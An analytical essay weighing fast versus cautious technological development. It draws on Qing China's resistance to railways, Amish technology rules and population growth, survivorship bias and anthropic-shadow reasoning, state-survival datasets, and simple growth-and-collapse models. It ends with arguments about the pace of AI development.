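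Unlike Tokugawa Japan, Qing China was already exposed to foreign military pressure. Britain had defeated it in one war, Britain and France together had defeated it in another, and the British negotiator travelled up the Yangtze by gunboat to discuss the railway. Sweden's parliament responded to a war among its neighbours by paying for railways, but the same kind of pressure gave Chinese officials a reason to refuse them, because the powers threatening China were also the ones offering to build them.

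The refusal lasted about thirty years. When war with Japan began in 1894, China had a few hundred kilometres of track, while Japan, a far smaller country, had more than 3,000. China lost, partly because the shortage of railways made it harder to move troops and supplies, but also because of a neglected navy, divided commands and poor finances. Foreign powers then obtained the right to build and run railways across much of its territory, which was what Shen had tried to prevent. Li Hongzhang, the most powerful reforming official, had thought Shen's policy unrealistic from the beginning. The Woosung line reopened in 1898.

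### How the Amish decide

The Amish are a Christian group of Swiss and German origin who live mostly in the United States. They have no central authority on technology. Each church district, a congregation of about 20 to 40 households, has its own mostly unwritten rules, called the Ordnung, which cover clothing and behaviour as well as machines.

A new device usually arrives when one member starts using it. If nobody minds, it may spread without a formal decision. If people object, the district's ministers discuss it and may allow a trial, impose conditions or ask the owner to get rid of it. Twice a year, before communion, the ministers go over the rules and each member says whether he or she agrees with them. A seriously divided congregation may postpone communion until it settles the matter. Baptised members who persistently break the rules face expulsion and shunning. In large settlements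 the bishops of different districts consult each other, but neighbouring churches can still reach different decisions.

The Amish judge a device mainly by its likely effect on the family and the church. Most may ride in a car but not own one, because car owners could easily work, shop and socialise far from home. Many churches allow a telephone in a shed shared by several households but not in the kitchen. Some farmers use a tractor engine to run machinery at the barn while horses work the fields. A blanket ban is often unnecessary, because limiting who owns a machine, or where they keep it, can prevent most of the effects people fear. The Amish also learn from their neighbours, who have usually lived with a technology for years before a church district has to decide.

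Amish rules on technology are a poor model for managing technologies that endanger everyone. An Amish district can keep televisions out of its own homes, but it has no influence over a laboratory in the next county. The Amish also do not speed up the development of protective technologies, since their children normally leave school at about fourteen and very few go into research.

### Could the Amish prevail through numbers?

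The Amish have nevertheless grown faster than almost any other group in the country. The Young Center's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026), from a research centre at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania, estimates that 421,200 lived in North America in June 2026, up 32 percent since 2017. Holmes's *Amish Population Surpasses 400,000* puts the population at about 5,000 in 1900 and 177,910 in 2000. Outsiders rarely join, so almost all the growth comes from large families whose children stay. The centre's director, Steve Nolt, told WYSO (2024), an Ohio radio station, that families average six or seven children and that nearly 90 percent of the children join the church as adults.

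In *Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth?* (2010), the political scientist Eric Kaufmann argued that strict religious groups with high birth rates could greatly increase their share of the population while secular birth rates stay low. The economist Robin Hanson expects falling birth rates to shrink the world's dominant culture and slow its innovation, after which insular and fertile groups such as the Amish and ultra-Orthodox Jews could replace it within a few centuries. If so, a society could outcompete faster-developing neighbours without matching their technology.

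If the Amish population kept doubling every 20 years, it would reach the present US population of about 340 million in a little over 190 years. *How Do I Count Thee*, a study of Amish growth, found that households, church districts and ordained men mostly doubled at close to that rate. Recent growth has been somewhat slower, with a doubling time of about 22 years based on growth since 2017, and 28 years based on the past year's increase of 10,245 people, or about 2.5 percent. At the past year's rate, the Amish would need about 270 years to reach 340 million.

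A single year's estimate is not very reliable. Amish America's *The Amish Now Live In Mexico* (2026) reports that the estimated population of Holmes County, Ohio, fell slightly even though the settlement gained ten districts. Across North America, the number of districts rose by 5.5 percent in the same year.

Whether the growth can last depends first on defection. If nobody joins from outside and every member marries, then:

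next generation ÷ present generation = children per couple × share who join ÷ 2

If families average six children and 88 percent of those children join, each generation is 2.64 times the size of the last. Assuming 28-year generations, the population then doubles every 20 years. With five children and 85 percent joining, the lowest figures that fit the Young Center's description, doubling takes about 26 years. With three children and 70 percent, growth almost stops. Both numbers can change. The Hutterites, a related group who share all their property, averaged around ten children per married woman in the mid-twentieth century and about half as many by the end of the century.

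Whole congregations can defect as well. The population figures cover only groups that travel by horse and buggy, so a church that accepts cars drops out of the count. Amish America reports that several new factions have formed in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, some much more progressive than others, and that any that adopted cars would no longer be counted. The published growth is therefore net of such past defections, which makes it more impressive. But because whole congregations can leave together, many people could abandon the restrictions quickly and still farm the same land.

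Land is a second limit. Cheap, fertile farmland is the first reason the Young Center lists for starting new settlements, and high land prices push families out of Lancaster County. So far they have found room elsewhere. The Young Center's *Growth of Amish Settlements and Districts, 2017–2026* (2026) records an increase from 98 to 156 districts in Missouri and from 91 to 143 in Kentucky. But the United States has only about 880 million acres of farmland, much of it dry. At 80 acres per household, all of that land would support 11 million households, or perhaps 50 million people. If the Amish population doubled every 20 years, it would reach that number in about 140 years.

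The Amish population could keep growing without new farms, and many Amish already work in carpentry, construction and small shops. This work puts pressure on their rules about technology, because customers expect to reach businesses by telephone and competitors use computers. Running out of land would probably weaken those rules before it stopped the population from growing.

The greatest weakness in the argument is that the Amish depend on a state they don't run. They are pacifists who refuse military service, but they rely on American soldiers, police, courts and modern hospitals. Congress exempted many of them from Social Security in 1965, and in 1972 the Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin could not make their children attend high school. A country can easily grant such exemptions to about one person in 800. If the Amish were half the population, either the other half would have to defend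 the country and train its doctors, or the Amish would have to change.

A less tolerant state could end Amish growth much sooner. In Europe, where the Amish began, their churches gradually disappeared, and the last congregation merged with the Mennonites in 1937. Many members had emigrated, and those who stayed found it harder to live apart from the society around them. High birth rates seem to help a cautious group most when it has cheap land and a government that leaves it alone.

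### Distance and protectors

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, collects many more societies that took unusual paths. In *No True Scotland* he mentions the Khitan, who ruled part of northern China with a dual system of government, and Pacific islanders who made navigational charts from sticks. Cahokia, near present-day St Louis, grew into a powerful hierarchical society without writing. Maas thinks such cases show that more paths of technological development are workable than people tend to assume.

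Critics can object that these societies were never true technological civilisations, so they reveal little about modern ones. Maas finds most definitions of a "true" civilisation arbitrary or circular, but takes more seriously a version of the objection which holds that the industrial revolution changed how technology develops. The economist Robert Heilbroner wrote of an "economic force field" under capitalism that makes the path of technical change more predictable than it was in ancient China or Rome.

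Maas replies that farming societies before the industrial revolution were constantly changing too. Historians disagree about whether that revolution depended on coal, population, printing, a culture of improvement or something else, so nobody can say which earlier choices were irrelevant to it. Slower change may make it easier to see what a single technology did, because the next one arrives later. He accepts that recent societies may teach us more, but wants people to weigh the older cases instead of ruling them out.

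This is a good argument that many kinds of society are possible, but a weaker one that an unusual society can survive beside a stronger rival, because many of the older societies had no such rival nearby. Maas cites the cities that a Spanish expedition saw along the Amazon in the 1540s, which had vanished by the time Europeans next travelled the length of the river, a century later. Old World diseases had killed perhaps 95 percent of the people, and no choice about tools would have saved them from smallpox. Isolation had protected them until Europeans arrived, and far fewer places are isolated now.

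Distance mattered in the better-documented cases too. Japan's rulers controlled gun-making for more than two centuries while no foreign power attacked, and the Amish have kept their restrictions for over a century under the protection of the United States. Qing officials resisted railways for about thirty years, with foreign gunboats already on their rivers. The Ming voyages hardly belong in the comparison, since the government ended them mostly to save money.

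Foreign pressure forced the governments of Japan and China to change course on terms that others largely set. Two cases can't prove that restriction was the cause, especially since both countries were also behind the industrial powers in many technologies they had never tried to restrict. The American Amish still have their protector, so their growth shows how well restriction can work under protection, but not whether it could survive without that protection.

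## Survivorship bias in the historical record

Tokugawa Japan and Qing China became famous examples of restraint partly because foreign powers eventually forced them to change course. If a society turned down a dangerous technology and nothing much happened afterwards, few historians would write about it. A society that adopted everything new and destroyed itself might also be missing from the record, because its successors knew little about it. The surviving record may therefore make fast development look safer, and caution look weaker, than they were.

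Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, gives an example of survivorship bias. David looks for ten centenarians who follow a Mediterranean diet and finds that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. He has learned almost nothing about the diet, because anyone it failed to protect was already dead. If he had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had lived to 100, that would have been good evidence for it. To compare fast and slow technological development fairly, researchers would likewise have to choose societies before anyone knew how they would turn out.

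Part of Tomasik's case for delay, in his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, is open to this objection, which he doesn't raise. He argues that if people in the Middle Ages had been on the verge of building general AI, they would have made worse decisions than people today because their political structures and social norms were worse. History, he writes, is "almost monotonic toward improvements" in these respects. But societies whose institutions kept getting worse were probably more likely to fall apart and disappear from the historical record. RWallace's observation that another civilisation always took over when one faltered has a similar weakness, because nobody could have written RWallace's essay in a world where no other civilisation had taken over.

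### Which societies are missing

Histories that leave out fast societies that failed make speed look safer than it was. They also make caution look like a losing strategy when they count only the great powers as successes and omit cautious societies that lasted quietly. If a technology had ever killed everyone, nobody would be left to record it, so people always look back on a past without such a disaster, however great the danger was. Philosophers disagree about whether this last fact should change anyone's estimate of the danger.

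These omissions all favour speed, but small, cautious societies that stronger neighbours absorbed early probably left few records, and that omission favours caution. Some failures are also well remembered. The fall of Rome, for example, is better known than the survival of most of the states that outlived it. We can't tell by reasoning alone whether the record as a whole is biased towards speed or caution.

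An invented example shows how large the bias could be. Suppose 100 fast societies and 100 cautious ones start at the same time, and historians later learn what happened to all of them.

| Outcome | Fast societies | Cautious societies |
|---|---|---|
| Became dominant | 20 | 5 |
| Survived without dominating | 0 | 60 |
| Absorbed by a neighbour | 0 | 35 |
| Collapsed | 80 | 0 |

Only 20 percent of the fast societies survived, compared with 65 percent of the cautious ones, and about three quarters of the 85 surviving societies are cautious. But 80 percent of the 25 dominant powers were fast, so a historian who studied only those powers might advise ambitious governments to develop technology quickly.

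Whether a government should choose speed or caution depends on how much it values dominance relative to quiet survival. If dominance is worth 1, quiet survival v, and collapse or absorption 0, then speed is worth 0.20 on average and caution is worth 0.05 + 0.60v. Caution is better whenever v is above 0.25, so speed makes sense only for a government that values dominance more than four times as much as quiet survival. A few conquerors may have valued dominance that highly, but most of their subjects probably would not have.

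### Why the bias leaves part of the argument standing

The example undermines the claim that speed is good for the society that chooses it, but advocates of speed can reasonably reply that they mainly argue that fast societies end up dominant. That argument is about the survivors, so survivors are the right sample, just as centenarians are the right people to interview about what centenarians eat. In the example, most of the dominant powers are fast, and counting the 80 collapsed societies doesn't change that.

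The dominant powers may also matter out of proportion to their number. If each grows to ten times the size of a society that merely survives, the 20 fast societies hold about 65 percent of the surviving population but make up less than a quarter of the surviving societies. Even if every cautious government chose sensibly, a few societies that took risks and got lucky would still control most of the world.

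This reply works for relative power and influence over the final outcome, but not for survival, and it gives a government a reason to gamble only if the government cares about power or influence. Even if most dominant powers were fast, speed may not have caused their dominance. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 societies were fast and that every society had the same 5 percent chance of becoming dominant. Then 45 of the 50 dominant powers would be fast, even though speed had not helped them. To find out whether speed helps, researchers need to know how many fast and cautious societies there were at the start, including those that failed.

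### Counting the states that failed

Some researchers have begun to collect the failures. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), in *The vulnerability of aging states*, examined hundreds of premodern states with survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how the risk of death changes with age. The risk that a state would end rose steeply for roughly its first two centuries and then levelled off. Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023) puts the number of states at 324 and reports a similar pattern in Europe, the early Americas and China. Because the risk levelled off, a few states lasted far longer than usual, whereas a human's risk of dying doubles about every six or seven years, so very few people live much beyond 100.

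*States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (Resilience, 2024) reports that a second database, compiled by archaeologists and covering 291 political units, gave a similar result. But other studies have found no ageing. An earlier analysis of 42 ancient empires found that an empire was as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200. Harper, in *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences*, studied 87 civilisations that lasted from 14 to 1,150 years and estimated a constant risk of ending of 0.35 percent a year. That implies an average life of about 286 years. *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (Ciliberti, 2025) found a typical lifetime close to that, 300 years, and its lifetimes also fit the curve that a constant risk would produce.

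The disagreement matters to a cautious society that hopes to outlast its faster rivals. Waiting does no harm in itself if the risk is constant, but if states age, a young cautious state becomes more fragile while it waits, although its rivals do too. Scheffer and his co-authors suggest possible causes of ageing, including environmental degradation, growing inequality and increasing complexity. Careless growth could worsen environmental degradation, but layers of careful regulation could add to the complexity.

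The apparent safety of young states may come partly from the way researchers chose them. *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024) describes the collection from which the ageing study took its 324 premodern states. The full collection covers more than 440 states up to 2021. To be included, a state needed institutions that could function without relying on a ruler's charisma. A kingdom that fell apart when its founder died might not qualify. Although researchers built the dataset to include failures, leaving out such kingdoms would again create survivorship bias and make the early years look safer than they were.

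The collection also leaves out city-states and political units that were not states. Kemp and his assistant excluded another 30 cases, including the Venetian Empire, the Papal States and the Maya, because their dates or statehood were too uncertain. Venice and the Papal States each lasted about a thousand years or more, so excluding them removes some of the small, durable societies most relevant to a study of quiet survival.

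States often end in ways much less dramatic than a collapse. Kemp counts changes of dynasty in China and Rome's change from a republic to an empire as endings. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, a research centre at Cambridge, warns users about this and offers a stricter version of the data, in which a state ends only if it loses its independence for more than 25 years. Even a real collapse could leave most people better off. Resilience quotes an estimate that wealth inequality in the late western Roman Empire had reached three quarters of its theoretical maximum. Ordinary people might therefore have welcomed some of the 80 collapses in the invented example.

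Dominance may not protect a state for long either. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states*, a simulation of Old World history, found that very large states did not last correspondingly longer. In the model, a growing population produces more people who expect elite positions than there are positions to fill, and the state eventually breaks down. About 30 percent of the simulated states ended this way, and growing neighbours annexed the rest. Large states have few rivals strong enough to invade them, so they are more likely to survive until an internal crisis, which is how all of the largest simulated empires ended.

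If real empires behaved like this, a count of dominant powers at any one date would overstate what speed had achieved, because many of them would be heading for collapse. But their successors might also be fast societies. Because the mechanism of collapse is built into the simulation, the results show what would follow from it but are not independent evidence that it destroyed real empires.

None of these studies compares fast and cautious states. They include the failures that a fair test would need, but somebody would still have to record how quickly each state adopted new technology early in its life, compared with its neighbours. With an annual risk of failure of 0.2 percent, 67 percent of states would survive two centuries. With a risk of 0.8 percent, 20 percent would, which is roughly the gap in the invented example. People living at the time could hardly have noticed such small yearly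 risks, but the resulting gap would be easy to see among 324 states. Showing that speed had caused it would be much harder, because fast states probably also differed in their size, wealth and neighbours.

### Disasters that leave no observers

No dataset can include a world in which everyone died. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people who estimate the risk of such disasters from the past will therefore underestimate it. The paper uses the term "anthropic shadow" for the possible events that nobody could observe because they would have prevented observers from existing.

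Their simplest model has a disaster with probability P, which humanity survives with probability Q. Imagine 200 inhabited planets, each with a 50 percent chance of a giant volcanic eruption in a million years, and suppose that only 10 percent of eruptions leave survivors. About 100 planets have no eruption, and 10 of the other 100 come through one. Of the 110 planets that still have inhabitants, 10 have an eruption in their past, which is about 9 percent. In general, the share is:

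PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

An inhabitant who took 9 percent as the risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The error grows as the disaster becomes deadlier, and if Q is zero, no survivor anywhere has seen one. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that in that case people should have "no confidence" in estimates based on history. They thought the problem particularly affected estimates of the risk from asteroid impacts and giant eruptions, since much of the evidence comes from the Earth's rocks. The Moon keeps its craters whether or not anyone is alive on Earth, so its surface could in principle provide a fairer record of impacts, but scientists can't yet date enough of the craters precisely.

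Thomas accepts the arithmetic but thinks it answers the wrong question. The calculation shows what survivors would see given a known risk, whereas people on Earth know what happened and want to estimate the risk.

Suppose that a planet has come through eleven periods with one eruption, that 10 percent of eruptions leave survivors, and that its inhabitants want to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is one half or one eleventh. Among planets that survive, a record of one eruption is about four times as likely if the risk is high. Ćirković and his co-authors emphasise this effect. But a planet is about 280 times as likely to survive all eleven periods if the risk is low. Together, the two facts favour the low risk by about 70 to 1. The odds would be the same if eruptions killed nobody, so the deadliness of eruptions doesn't affect the estimate.

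Thomas also imagines a Martian called Jill, whose existence doesn't depend on the Earth's volcanoes. She can estimate the risk from the Earth's geological record in the ordinary way. Thomas argues that Jack, who lives on Earth and has the same record, should reach the same estimate, even though he could never have found a fatal eruption in his own past. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post whose author calls it "extremely uncertain", also argues against correcting for the effect.

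The most contested step in Thomas's argument concerns the number of people. A fatal eruption means that fewer people ever live, and some theories hold that learning which person you are should shift your beliefs towards worlds with fewer people. Thomas replies that if this affected ordinary reasoning about chance, even the odds on a coin flip might depend on how many people would exist as a result. He accepts that others will dispute this. Still, his argument seems stronger than the original one, which leaves out the evidence that survival provides.

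If Thomas is right, humanity's long survival is evidence that the natural risk of extinction is low. He discusses a study that estimated the annual risk of extinction from the roughly 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed. That record is a million times stronger evidence for a risk of one in 100 million than for a risk of about one in 14,000.

The record for dangerous technologies is far shorter. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. If they carried a 1 percent annual risk of a fatal disaster, people would have had a 44 percent chance of surviving until now, compared with 92 percent if the annual risk were 0.1 percent. Survival so far therefore favours the lower figure by only about two to one. Ćirković and colleagues agree that deep history usually reveals little about man-made dangers. For new technologies, the short record is a much bigger problem than the anthropic shadow.

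### What near misses can add

Near misses provide more evidence than a count of catastrophes, because people live to report them. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system warned of an American missile attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it a false alarm. Incidents like this show that a dangerous situation arose, even though no war followed.

*When Communication Enables Catastrophe*, an analysis of nuclear risk and the survival of technological civilisations, bases its estimates on the frequency of such incidents, taken from a catalogue of eight, and the chance that one escalates. Eight incidents are too few to estimate that chance, so the researchers assume a value with a wide range of uncertainty. They present the results as consequences of their assumptions, not as a forecast.

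Even a rough estimate of the risk depends heavily on that assumption. Eight incidents in about 80 years is about one every ten years. If each had a 1 percent chance of becoming a nuclear catastrophe, the annual risk would be 0.1 percent, or about 10 percent over a century. With a 10 percent chance each, it would be 1 percent a year, or about 63 percent over a century.

The general version of the model in *Anthropic Shadow* suggests one way to choose between these figures. It initially treats every chance of a disaster being fatal, from 0 to 100 percent, as equally likely, then updates on the disasters that people have survived. After eight survivals, the average estimate of the chance that the next one will be fatal is 1 in 10. But someone who expected good safeguards and started with an estimate near 1 percent would have little reason to change it, because they would have predicted eight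 harmless incidents. The near misses make very high estimates implausible, but they leave a wide range open.

Governments keep many military incidents secret, so the true number of near misses is probably higher than the published one. Counting the secret incidents would raise the estimate of how often danger arises but lower the estimate of how often an incident turns into a catastrophe, since none of them did. Better records of how each incident ended would help more than a longer list. For example, if several independent safeguards remained when Petrov made his decision, the danger was much smaller than if everything depended on him.

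Even if the estimate were high, a cautious country would gain little competitive advantage, because a large nuclear war would ruin countries that had never built a bomb along with those that had. In the invented example, the cautious societies survived so much more often because every collapse was local. If some of the 80 collapses had spread to everyone, the cautious societies would have lost much of that advantage.

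## Faster growth with a risk of collapse

A disaster that happens once in several generations can cancel out a large advantage in growth. Suppose a cautious society's output grows by 2 percent every year. A fast society's output grows by 4 percent, but each year there is a 1 percent chance of a collapse that destroys 90 percent of that output. The last premise of the case for speed is that such harm comes too late, or spreads too widely, for the cautious society to pull ahead. In this example, that premise is true only under some conditions.

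### Why rare losses count for so much

Growth multiplies, so a gain and a loss of the same percentage don't cancel out. An economy that loses half its output and then grows by half ends up with three quarters of what it had. The ordinary average of yearly growth rates therefore overstates what a society can expect over a long period. The average of the logarithms gives the right answer, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition. If output normally grows at rate g, and a collapse with yearly probability p destroys a share d of it, then:

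typical yearly growth = (1 + g) × (1 − d)^p − 1

The p is an exponent because a society goes through about pT collapses in T years, and each one multiplies its output by 1 − d. For the fast society, the formula gives 1.04 × 0.1^0.01 − 1, or about 1.6 percent, which is less than the cautious society's 2 percent. The two would break even if the fast society's chance of collapse were about 0.84 percent a year, or one collapse every 119 years. If a collapse destroyed only half of output, the break-even chance would rise to 2.8 percent. If it destroyed everything, no growth rate could make up for it.

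After a century, the cautious society has 7.2 times its original output. The fast society's position depends on its luck.

| Collapses in 100 years | Chance | Fast society's output (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 50.5 |
| One | 37% | 5.1 |
| Two or more | 26% | 0.5 or less |

These outcomes average about 20, nearly three times the cautious society's output, but about nine tenths of that average comes from the 37 percent of histories without a collapse. In the other 63 percent, the fast society is behind the cautious one.

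The cautious society's advantage grows very slowly, however. After a thousand years the fast society would still be ahead about one time in three, and its chance of being ahead would take more than six thousand years to fall to one in ten. Few societies would last long enough for the typical growth rate to determine which is ahead, since Harper's and Ciliberti's studies both suggest that civilisations and empires last roughly 300 years.

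### Bet-hedging

Biologists use the term bet-hedging for a strategy that gives up some average success in return for less variation. The standard example is a desert plant that lives for one year and leaves seeds in the soil, which Dan Cohen modelled in 1966. Suppose one year in five is dry, and a seed that sprouts leaves four seeds in a wet year and none in a dry one. If all the seeds sprout every year, their number multiplies by 3.2 on average, but the first drought kills the whole line. If half stay dormant each year, the average falls to 2.1, but the line survives and its number typically multiplies by 1.8 a year.

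Real plants seem to follow this logic. Lawrence Venable, who studied desert annuals in Arizona for decades, found that the species whose success varied most from year to year kept more of their seeds dormant.

Dormancy helps a plant because a drought hits all the sprouted seeds at once. Mice eat some seeds and miss others, so a plant whose seeds all sprouted would lose a few to mice every year but hardly ever lose them all, and it would benefit much less from dormancy. Whether losses are independent or simultaneous also matters when many fast societies compete with a cautious one.

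### Many fast societies

In a group of 100 fast societies of equal size whose collapses are independent, one society collapses in an average year, which costs the group 0.9 percent of its output. The group grows by 1.04 × 0.991 − 1, or about 3.1 percent a year, well above the cautious society's 2 percent. Each fast society still faces a collapse about once a century, and its citizens might well prefer to live in a more cautious one. Fast development outcompetes cautious development across the group, even though it is a bad choice for the typical society that adopts it.

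This result holds only if survivors keep expanding into the places that collapsed societies leave, so that the group still consists of many societies of similar size. Otherwise a few lucky societies would eventually produce most of the output. The group's growth would then depend on their luck, and would fall back towards 1.6 percent. Technologies tend to outlast the societies that made them, which would probably make it easier for survivors to rebuild.

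Only a few societies are needed. If two fast societies shared their output equally every year, the luckier one would always rebuild the other, and their joint output would typically grow by about 2.75 percent a year. With ten societies, it would grow by 3.0 percent. Real groups would do somewhat worse, because neighbours rarely share so generously and a conqueror may take decades to restore what it has taken over.

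The assumption that societies collapse independently is more doubtful. Societies that trade, borrow from each other and use the same technologies tend to have the same weaknesses. Around 1200 BCE, the Mycenaean palaces, the Hittite empire and the trading city of Ugarit all fell within a few decades. If all the fast societies collapsed in the same years, the group would grow at 1.6 percent, no faster than a single member, and a cautious society that escaped the disaster would overtake them.

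### When the disaster reaches everyone

A faster society's collapse may also damage a cautious one. If each collapse destroys 90 percent of the cautious society's output, its growth of 2 percent a year becomes a decline of about 0.3 percent a year.

| Who collapses | Typical growth, fast | Typical growth, cautious |
|---|---|---|
| One fast society, alone | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Many fast societies, at different times | 3.1% (whole group) | 2.0% |
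| All the fast societies, at the same time | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Fast and cautious societies together | 1.6% | −0.3% |

In the last case, the fast society gains about 2 percent a year on the cautious one whether or not a disaster comes. The cautious society gets nothing in return for its restraint. If it had grown by 4 percent a year without adding to the danger, it would have suffered the same collapses and kept up with the fast society.

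A country's own development might add to the danger. Suppose each of ten countries adds half a percentage point to the yearly chance of a shared collapse if it chooses speed. Choosing speed raises a country's growth by about 1.9 points, and the extra risk lowers it by about 1.2 points, so each country does better by choosing speed whatever the others do. But when all ten choose it, the chance of collapse reaches about 5 percent a year and every country typically shrinks by more than 7 percent a year. All ten could have grown by 2 percent a year if they had held back. If each country added a full percentage point of risk instead, the extra risk would lower its growth by 2.3 points, more than it gained from speed, and even a selfish government would hold back.

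*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds a similar threshold in a model of two competing firms. Each firm chooses how quickly to advance its technology, while safety improves at a fixed, slower pace. Once the leader's technology gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, the only stable outcome is a race. When it is high, neither firm can do better by racing, so the leader pauses until safety or its rival catches up. At intermediate levels either outcome can be stable, and a firm may race simply because it expects its rival to.

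Shared danger can therefore restrain fast competitors as well as harm cautious ones. The firms in the model count only their own lost profits, so they may race at a level of risk that the public would find unacceptable. They also know how large the risk is, whereas real rivals might disagree about it and keep racing because the more optimistic one would see no reason to stop.

### Winning too late

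Even a collapse that hits only the fast society may come too late to help its cautious neighbour. The fast society has a 37 percent chance of going 100 years without a collapse, by which time its output would have grown about sevenfold relative to its neighbour's. If a threefold advantage is enough to absorb the neighbour, it needs only 57 years and has a 56 percent chance of avoiding collapse for that long. After 119 years without a collapse, its lead would be tenfold, and losing 90 percent of its output in a collapse would only bring it back level with its neighbour.

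If the faster society conquers the cautious one, the competition ends before their typical growth rates can determine the outcome. Conquest also exposes the cautious society's people to the next collapse, since they now live under the government that is taking the risks.

Scott Alexander describes an extreme case in *Studies On Slack*, on Slate Star Codex. On an imaginary planet, a solar flare once an eon kills every animal without a magnetic shield. Shielded animals survive, but they need 1 percent more food. Between flares the unshielded animals outcompete them, until the only shielded animals left are a few recent mutants. The flare then kills everything else, and the mutants' descendants repopulate the planet. Some of those descendants lose their shields and outcompete the rest, and the cycle repeats. If a flare comes when there are unusually few mutants, the species dies out.

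Even a 1 percent disadvantage compounds over generations. If shielding reduced the animals' offspring by 1 percent, a population that began with equal numbers of both kinds would have only one shielded animal for every 23,000 unshielded ones after a thousand generations. The disaster kills all the unshielded animals together and the shielded ones survive. Caution won in such a case in the growth example, but it keeps losing here because so few shielded animals are left when the disaster comes.

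Societies differ from these animals in ways that favour caution. The animals compete for a limited supply of food, whereas a country's economy doesn't have to shrink because its neighbour's grows. People can also see a danger coming and adopt a shield that their parents did without. But the example shows that even a precaution that is worthwhile in the long run only works if somebody can sustain it until then.

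Alexander's solution is competition at two levels. A cell that multiplies without limit outcompetes its neighbours and causes cancer. Bodies mostly prevent this because their cells share genes, including some for destroying dangerous cells, and bodies with better defences leave more offspring. Laws and company policies can restrain individuals in a similar way.

Rewarding restraint without such rules can backfire. In one experiment, scientists killed off groups of insects that grew too numerous, hoping the insects would evolve to have smaller families. Instead, the insects evolved to eat one another's young. Countries can face the same problem, since they usually have no effective authority above them. There is also only one world, so competition between worlds can't select for better rules.

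### Rain and minefields

If a collapse hit everyone, no competitor would be left to pull ahead, so the question for humanity as a whole is how fast to move through a dangerous period. Robin Hanson offers two comparisons in *Tiptoe Or Dash To Future?*, on Overcoming Bias. Someone crossing a fixed distance in the rain should go as fast as possible, because every extra second means getting wetter. Someone crossing a minefield should go slowly, because the extra time makes it easier to spot the mines.

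Hanson gives two reasons to develop technology quickly. People might run out of the resources that today's technology needs before they reach the next stage, and a slower transition leaves more time for "crazy outbreaks", when normally tolerable institutions go badly wrong. But he also argues that slower development would let a limited number of thoughtful people give each change more attention. He guesses that faster is better but calls the question open.

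He adds that faster growth might cause more outbreaks per year but still reduces the total number as long as doubling the speed less than doubles their frequency. Suppose the dangerous period would last 50 years at today's speed, with a yearly risk of 0.2 percent. The total risk would be 9.5 percent. At double the speed the period would last 25 years, so the total risk would be lower as long as the yearly risk stayed below about 0.4 percent.

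| Yearly risk at double speed | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Still 0.2% | 4.9% |
| Doubles to 0.4% | 9.5% |
| Quadruples to 0.8% | 18% |

The first row, rain, represents what Bostrom calls state risk, which comes from living with existing technology, such as large nuclear arsenals. Transition risk comes from developing or introducing something new. If the danger of each new technology doesn't depend on when people develop it, speed doesn't change the total risk, as in the second row. Hurrying increases the total only when it makes each step more dangerous, as in a minefield.

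### An early attempt to put numbers on the choice

Nick Beckstead applied this reasoning to advanced AI in a 2015 GiveWell Blog post, also called *Differential technological development*. Developing AI faster would leave less time to prepare for its dangers. But if AI turned out to be safe, it might protect people from other disasters, and the sooner it arrived, the less time they would be exposed to those disasters.

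Beckstead took his figures from a survey at a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk. The median participant put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19 percent, with AI responsible for 5 percentage points. Beckstead spread the other 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015 and assumed that safe advanced AI would make the remaining risks negligible. Bringing AI forward by five years would then remove about 0.82 points of other risk. The haste would cancel out that benefit if it increased the risk from AI by about 16 percent, from 5 points to a little over 5.8.

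He gave an example in which faster development slightly reduces total risk. If 20 more years of safety research would halve the AI risk, each year of haste adds 0.125 percentage points of AI risk and removes about 0.16 points of other risk. Small changes in the assumptions reverse this result. If the research took 15 years instead, each year of haste would add about 0.17 points of AI risk. Brian Tomasik commented that he thought the risk from AI was nearly ten times all the other risks combined. On that view, a year of haste would do net harm if it raised the AI risk by more than about 0.12 percent of its starting value.

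Beckstead had little confidence in the survey, and its participants had probably come because they were unusually worried about catastrophes. He also pointed out that risks would not be spread evenly across the century. If AI was due in 2050 and a dangerous form of nanotechnology in 2060, bringing AI forward to 2045 would not reduce the risk from nanotechnology. The model also left out which country would get advanced AI first. The model is still useful for showing which numbers the answer depends on, but the figures used in it were opinions from 2008.

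### Can faster growth make the world safer?

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes the most developed case for faster progress. It begins with pure state risk, where the yearly chance of a permanent catastrophe depends only on the level of technology. The world passes through each level once on the way to a higher one, and faster progress means spending less time at each. If the yearly risk eventually falls towards zero quickly enough, faster progress reduces the total risk. If it never does, catastrophe is eventually certain at any speed.

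Stopping technological development is the worst choice in this model, because even a small yearly risk makes catastrophe nearly certain if it lasts forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine repeatedly returning the world to its condition in 1924. Each year might be safer at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again each time, and eventually one would presumably end in disaster.

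This first model gives no reason to expect that the risk will ever fall, so they add a government that can trade wealth for safety. Let A be the level of technology, which sets how much people could consume, and let x be the share of that they actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, whether by spending on protection or by banning risky methods of production. Then:

yearly risk = constant × A^α × x^β

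Technology makes the world more dangerous if policy stays the same, but because β is larger than α, a richer society can reduce the risk by giving up some of the consumption that technology makes possible. In the paper's worked example, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people keep consuming the same amount, both x and the risk fall by half.

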